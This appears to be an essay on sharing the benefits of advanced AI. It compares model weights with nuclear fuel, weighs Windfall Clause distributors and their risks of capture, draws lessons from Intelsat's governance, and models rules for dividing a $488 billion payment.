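A large power reactor uses roughly 25 tonnes of fresh fuel a year, so a supplier can punish a broken promise by withholding the next delivery. A supplier of model weights can't do this, because weights do not run out. The largest Llama 3.1 model fills about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and would take less than two hours to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Inspectors can find that 8 kilograms of plutonium are missing, but copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner might never know about the copy.

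This also undermines the cleverest part of the Acheson–Lilienthal plan, which was to spread nuclear plants among countries. A government that seized a nuclear plant would have gained only that plant, whereas one that seized a data centre holding a dangerous model's weights could pass them to anyone. Data centres elsewhere would not help the rest of the world get the weights back.

The comparison with uranium works better for chips. They are physical, few companies can make the best ones, and they become outdated, so a country that loses its supplier falls behind gradually. But chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, as O'Keefe points out, so restricting them blocks more of those uses. And a country that already has the weights may need only a few chips to misuse them.

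The knowledge that students took home from places like Argonne was the nuclear equivalent of copied model weights. India could lose its Canadian supplier and still know how to extract plutonium. But a trained scientist still needed a reactor and years of work, whereas a stolen model could be useful the same day.

The only sensible way to share AI systems that could help someone build a weapon is as a monitored service, with the supplier keeping the weights. Ordinary medical or farming models add little to what a weapon-maker could already do. Recipients should get the weights for these, so that nobody can use the models to coerce them.

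Countries that receive only a service still need protection in case the supplier cuts it off for political reasons. In 2019 the IAEA opened a reserve in Kazakhstan with enough low-enriched uranium to fill the core of one large power reactor. A country that complies with IAEA safeguards can buy from the reserve if its usual supply fails and it cannot get fuel elsewhere.

A group of countries could set up something similar for AI, with an independent operator running models one or two generations old in data centres in several countries. The operator would have to hold the weights, so it would need very good security, and companies would probably refuse to give it their newest systems. The operator could immediately suspend a user for trying to make a weapon. In any other dispute, a country would keep its access unless a panel that the supplier did not control found a breach of the safety rules.

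## Deciding who governs the scheme and who receives

Whoever chooses the members of an independent panel can influence its decisions. This problem is much larger for the distributor under a Windfall Clause, which might control hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Its designers have to decide who runs it, who can remove those people and who gets the money.

### Four tests for a distributor

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest four tests for a distributor. It should be effective, doing as much good as possible with each dollar or at least repairing harm from AI such as unemployment. It should be accountable, so that its managers cannot steer money to their friends or their own countries. Publishing the reasons for decisions and requiring two people to approve every payment would help. It should also be legitimate, giving the people it serves some say, perhaps by letting them elect managers or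 take them to court. Finally, it has to be acceptable to companies, since nobody can force them to sign, and letting them influence the spending might persuade them.

The scheme's aims conflict. A dollar usually does the most good in the poorest countries, but people elsewhere may object to a scheme that gives them nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues mention one compromise, which is to give each country a set amount for projects, possibly in proportion to its population. Accountability is harder to reconcile with influence for companies, because a company could use that influence to direct its donation towards its own customers.

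### Three routes for the money

O'Keefe and colleagues sketch three possible distributors. One is the Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund, in which experts in fields such as public health and economics would make grants to projects that improve lives cheaply. The managers would live in different countries and could not approve grants that mainly benefited their own countries. A cap on the size of each grant would limit the damage from a corrupt decision. An outside body would have a contractual right to sue managers who misused the money. In the United States, usually only a state's attorney general can sue such managers, and attorneys general have little incentive to do it.

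These are good protections against theft, but they do less to stop honest experts from misjudging what people need, because the recipients have no vote. Another suggestion, anonymous voting on grants, would make managers harder to bribe, since nobody could check how they voted, but it would also hide who was responsible for a bad grant.

The second sketch, the Windfall Trust, would make every living person an equal beneficiary. The trust could pay people directly or invest the money for later. Beneficiaries could sue trustees who neglected their duties, though few people would go to court over a share worth about $60. The trust would also need a list of everyone alive, and a government that supplied its part of the list could invent citizens or leave out people it disliked.

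The trust might also buy the company or some of its assets, which would return part of the donation to shareholders. O'Keefe and colleagues think this could make the Windfall Clause more appealing to companies. But it would also give companies an easy way to take back what they had donated. If the trust paid $400 billion for assets worth $300 billion, shareholders would gain $100 billion at everyone else's expense.

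In the AI for Good Fund, an oversight body would finance teams called pods, which would use AI to advance the United Nations' development goals in areas such as health and infrastructure. Governments, AI companies, development experts and elected representatives could share its seats. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that this body would be fairly safe from corruption because it could pay only the pods. But it could also create, merge and close pods, so anyone who controlled it could close the ones they disliked. AI companies with seats would have a conflict of interest, since they would help decide which pods got money and could then sell those pods computing power.

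| Distributor | Route of the money | Who decides | Where someone could capture it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund | Company to expert managers to projects | The experts | Managers do not answer to recipients |
| Windfall Trust | Company to trust to every person | The trustees | False lists of recipients, or an overpriced buyout |
| AI for Good Fund | Company to oversight body to pods | Governments, AI companies, experts and elected members | Companies vote on funding for their own customers |

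### The organisation now called the Windfall Trust

A nonprofit called the Windfall Trust now exists, but it does a different job from the trust in the sketch. It grew out of a project at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technology. The institute's *The Windfall Trust* describes a fund belonging to all of humanity, which would pay the most vulnerable people first and eventually give everyone a minimum income. The Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust* lists legal forms the project wanted to investigate, including a Swiss association, a Guernsey trust and a waqf, a perpetual Islamic endowment.

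The project began to split off as a separate nonprofit in late 2024. CSIS's *Planning for the AI-Powered Economy with Windfall's Adrian Brown* calls it a "policy accelerator" that prepares governments for the economic effects of AI. The project runs working groups in several countries and publishes a collection of policy proposals, which the Windfall Trust's *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* presents as a starting point for governments with no plan for large-scale job losses.

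The Windfall Trust has no windfall to distribute yet, so it makes sense for it to help governments plan. But it has already taken money from OpenAI, a possible signatory. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced a grant to expand the working groups and start an international one. The Trust is one of 14 recipients that will share $1 million in cash, an average of about $71,000 each, and up to $1 million in credit for OpenAI's models. That is too little to buy much influence, but the groups will study fiscal policy, which could include taxes on OpenAI. An organisation that hopes to distribute a windfall should limit what it accepts from companies that might have to contribute to it.

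Anna Yelizarova, a founding researcher of the Windfall Trust, supports paying everyone a global dividend. In *The Missing Institution*, she argues that the original Windfall Clause is probably insufficient because companies can shift, hide or reinvest their profits. She considers other sources of money, including shares in AI companies and taxes that governments would pass on to an international fund. AI developers could also require customers that replace much of their workforce to pay into the fund, though she accepts that this would fail if the developers did not cooperate.

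### How votes followed use at Intelsat

Nobody has tried any of the three distributors, but Intelsat, an international organisation that ran a worldwide satellite network until 2001, had to decide who paid, who voted and who benefited.

The American government wanted to build a worldwide satellite network before the Soviet Union did and to use it to gain influence in poorer countries. It also wanted to stop AT&T from building a private network that would mainly serve rich countries. In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to find foreign partners. Two years later the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed an interim agreement that founded Intelsat.

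Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes an agreement under which members supplied capital, paid to use the satellites and earned a return on their investment. Each member's votes depended on its expected use of the system, which officials estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls of more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American share because of places such as Hawaii. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes, and the rules guaranteed it at least 50.5%.

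Even so, it needed another 12.5% of the votes for fourteen kinds of important decision, so at least some Europeans had to agree. If members were still deadlocked after 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% for some decisions, such as those on budgets, contracts and launches. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5%, so Europe could delay these decisions but not block them for ever. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

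Developing countries had no part in the first negotiations. Within a month of the 1962 law, American officials had decided to leave them and the United Nations out. They expected developing countries to want one vote per country, and they feared that the Soviet Union would use the United Nations to delay the talks.

The European countries accepted American control partly because the United States promised to negotiate a permanent agreement later. It kept this promise, unlike its wartime promises to Britain. The interim agreement required the United States to call a conference and set out principles for the new terms, and everyone expected the American lead in technology to shrink. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40% and ended COMSAT's management of the system after a transition that lasted until 1979.

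An assembly in which every country had one vote now set general policy. A board with votes weighted by each country's use of the system chose the satellites and set the prices. *Communication Breakdown?* (Katkin 2005) reports that the United States accounted for 22% of Intelsat's traffic in 1999, so COMSAT had to provide about 22% of the capital and had the same share of the board's votes.

### What poorer countries gained

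Intelsat probably brought satellite communications to poorer countries much sooner than they would otherwise have had them. AT&T was working on satellites that moved across the sky and needed expensive ground stations. Intelsat used satellites that stay above the same point on the equator, so countries could connect with simpler equipment. It reached every continent by 1969, and by the late 1990s it served almost every populated place on earth.

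Every country also paid the same price for the same service. Katkin explains that this arguably made busy routes subsidise quiet ones. When competition forced Intelsat to cut prices in rich countries, it had to cut them in poor countries too. But service was never free, and Intelsat's charges had to cover its costs.

Poorer countries' votes had little to do with this. For Cold War and military reasons, American officials pushed for satellites that suited these countries before most of them had joined. The permanent agreement itself required equal prices, so the board could not charge more to countries that had few votes because they made few calls. A rule like that can help a poor country more than a seat on the board.

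### Why Intelsat became a private company

In 1984 President Reagan decided that the national interest required satellite systems that would compete with Intelsat. Every other Intelsat member supported a resolution against new systems linking the United States and Europe, but American regulators approved such a system anyway. In 1988 an American company launched its first satellite for international services, and AT&T completed the first fibre-optic cable across an ocean. By 1996 cables carried three times as many ordinary calls as satellites did on American overseas routes.

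Competitors complained that Intelsat paid no income tax and was immune from lawsuits, while its managers complained that reaching a consensus among more than 140 members took too long. GAO's *Intelsat Privatization and the Implementation of the ORBIT Act* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, notes that Intelsat announced its decision to privatise in 1999. The next year, Congress passed a law, now part of the U.S. Code, that set conditions for the privatisation and barred Intelsat from offering additional services until it met them.

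Intelsat transferred its satellites to a private company in July 2001, and investors bought the company for $5 billion in 2005. A small public body called ITSO remained to protect countries that depended on the satellites. Sixty-nine countries with low incomes or few telephones qualified for contracts that held their prices at the old level until 2013. Bolivia and Kiribati were slightly too rich to qualify on income, though countries with no affordable alternative could apply separately.

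Katkin points out that fixed prices protected these countries from increases but did not give them a share of later savings. Suppose that prices elsewhere fell by 4% a year:

0.96¹² ≈ 0.61

After twelve years, a country still paying the old price would pay about 63% more than everyone else. American regulators reduced the problem by requiring cuts of at least 4% a year on routes to the United States that had no competition. A distributor that negotiates cheap access to AI should ask for the lowest price any customer pays, because a fixed price could soon be higher than what others pay.

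SES, which has bought Intelsat, now has these duties, according to ITSO (2026). ITSO still has to make sure that SES fulfils them, but it is short of secure funding. In terms of reference from June 2026, ITSO was looking for ways to ensure that SES provided the minimum funding ITSO needed. A watchdog is in a weak position if it relies on money from the company it supervises. Signatories to a Windfall Clause should therefore pay for its supervision in advance, through an endowment that they cannot take back.

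### Intelsat as a model for AI

Forethought suggests Intelsat as a model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). A few allies would sign an interim agreement quickly and settle the harder questions later. Weighted voting would leave the United States in the lead, while supermajority rules would give its allies real influence. The United States could have built Intelsat's satellites alone, but it needs Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories to make advanced chips, so it might accept these terms.

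A follow-up essay, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, puts most weight on giving the project a monopoly and preventing the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. In that plan the United States would hold 52% of the votes, so it could pass any decision that needed only a simple majority, even if every other member opposed it. The other members' protection would depend on which decisions required a larger majority.

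Forethought acknowledges that AGI would have far more important military uses than satellites, and it does not claim that an international project is a good idea. A reader of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* objected that a project shared among several countries might be unable to stop the technology from spreading. This would be a harder problem than at Intelsat, where a member could learn how a satellite worked without gaining the ability to build and launch one.

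The promise to renegotiate would also be worth less. Intelsat's members could wait nine years for a fairer agreement because the American lead was shrinking and they could build their own satellites in the meantime. If the first country to control AGI pulled further ahead every year, it would have little reason to give up votes later. Members should insist on agreeing the final voting shares, and the dates they take effect, before the project starts.

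In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) prefers to leave AGI to companies, with investors from many countries owning the shares and governments setting rules for responsible development. He thinks this would be more inclusive and practical than a project modeled on Intelsat, particularly if AGI arrives soon. It would be easier to start, since it is close to what already happens. But people can only buy shares if they have savings, so the poorest would get nothing unless someone bought shares for them.

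### Whether recipients should help to design the scheme

Intelsat let developing countries join after others had written the first rules, and AI schemes could easily repeat this. The Living Library's *Voice and Access in AI* summarises research by Sumaya Nur Adan and colleagues, who find that most of Africa, Latin America and South and Southeast Asia has little part in developing or governing AI.

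*The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) argues that on its present course benefit sharing will strengthen the United States and China, partly because both can use it to win allies. It suggests that poorer countries look for bargaining power and use it together. India, for example, was OpenAI's second-largest market in 2025, so it could demand help with developing AI locally as well as access to finished products.

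In an Oxford working paper from that December, *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) try to combine these demands with safety. They propose to redistribute economic gains, transfer technology and skills, and prevent the spread of dangerous capabilities. They also set out what countries need before they can use what they receive. Recipients know a great deal about these needs. A health ministry, for example, can tell a donor that its clinics lack electricity before the donor pays for an AI assistant.

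The contrary argument is that a scheme will fail if the companies and governments that pay for it lose their influence. Developing countries had a much stronger voice in the 1982 rules on seabed mining than in the first Intelsat agreement. The United States refused to join the seabed scheme, which has yet to produce any mining revenue, whereas Intelsat had a satellite in orbit within a year. American officials would probably never have accepted one vote per country for Intelsat. One vote per country can also be unfair, because countries with less than 5% of the world's people could form a majority.

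Each argument is right about a different decision. Companies need influence over the terms they sign, such as the threshold and rate, but they do not need to choose who receives the money. The Global Fund, which pays for HIV medicines, is a good model for the spending decisions. Its board has ten votes for donors, including companies and foundations, and ten for recipient countries, charities and affected communities. A decision normally needs two-thirds of each group, so neither can force a decision on the other.

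### Dividing $488 billion

The amount each person would receive from the $488.12 billion payment in O'Keefe and colleagues' example depends heavily on the rule for dividing it. An equal split among the world's population of about 8.3 billion would give each person about $59. If only the roughly 800 million people in extreme poverty shared the payment, each would receive about $610. The World Bank defines extreme poverty as living on less than $3 a day, after adjusting for local prices.

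| Rule | What people would receive in a year |
|---|---|
| Equal share per person | $59 each |
| Equal share per country | $2.5 billion for each of the UN's 193 members, or $1.70 per person in India and about $250,000 per person in Tuvalu |
| Only people in extreme poverty | $610 each |
| Half for everyone, half for people in extreme poverty | $29 for most people, $334 for those in extreme poverty |
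| Only residents of the United States | $1,430 each |

Equal shares per country are hard to justify, since a person in Tuvalu would receive almost 150,000 times as much as a person in India. Equal shares per person treat everyone alike and give everyone a reason to defend the scheme, but less than a tenth of the money would reach people in extreme poverty. Each person would receive $59, which most Americans would hardly notice. If only people in extreme poverty were paid, each would receive $610. That would more than double the income of someone living on $2 a day, because a dollar buys much more in a poor country.

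The last row shows what a national fund would do with the same money. Alaska's oil dividend goes only to residents of the state, and the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians pays its members from casino revenue. Yelizarova reports that the Cherokee payments come twice a year and range from $3,000 to $6,000, with children's shares held in trust until adulthood. Tribal law protects these payments, which makes them a good model for a secure entitlement. But a similar US fund would exclude about 96% of the world's people.

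Paying only the poor is difficult in practice. Many poor people work without payslips, so a distributor cannot easily check what they earn. A strict cut-off would also give $610 to someone living on $2.99 a day and nothing to a neighbour living on $3.01. The distributor could avoid both problems by paying everyone in the poorest districts and adding more districts as its income grew. Yelizarova similarly suggests starting a global dividend in the poorest communities and then expanding it.

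That would also make small early payments useful. The $890 million that four technology companies would have owed on their recent profits is too little to divide among everyone, but it could pay $610 each to nearly 1.5 million people in a few very poor districts. The distributor would also learn how to find and pay people before a true windfall arrived.
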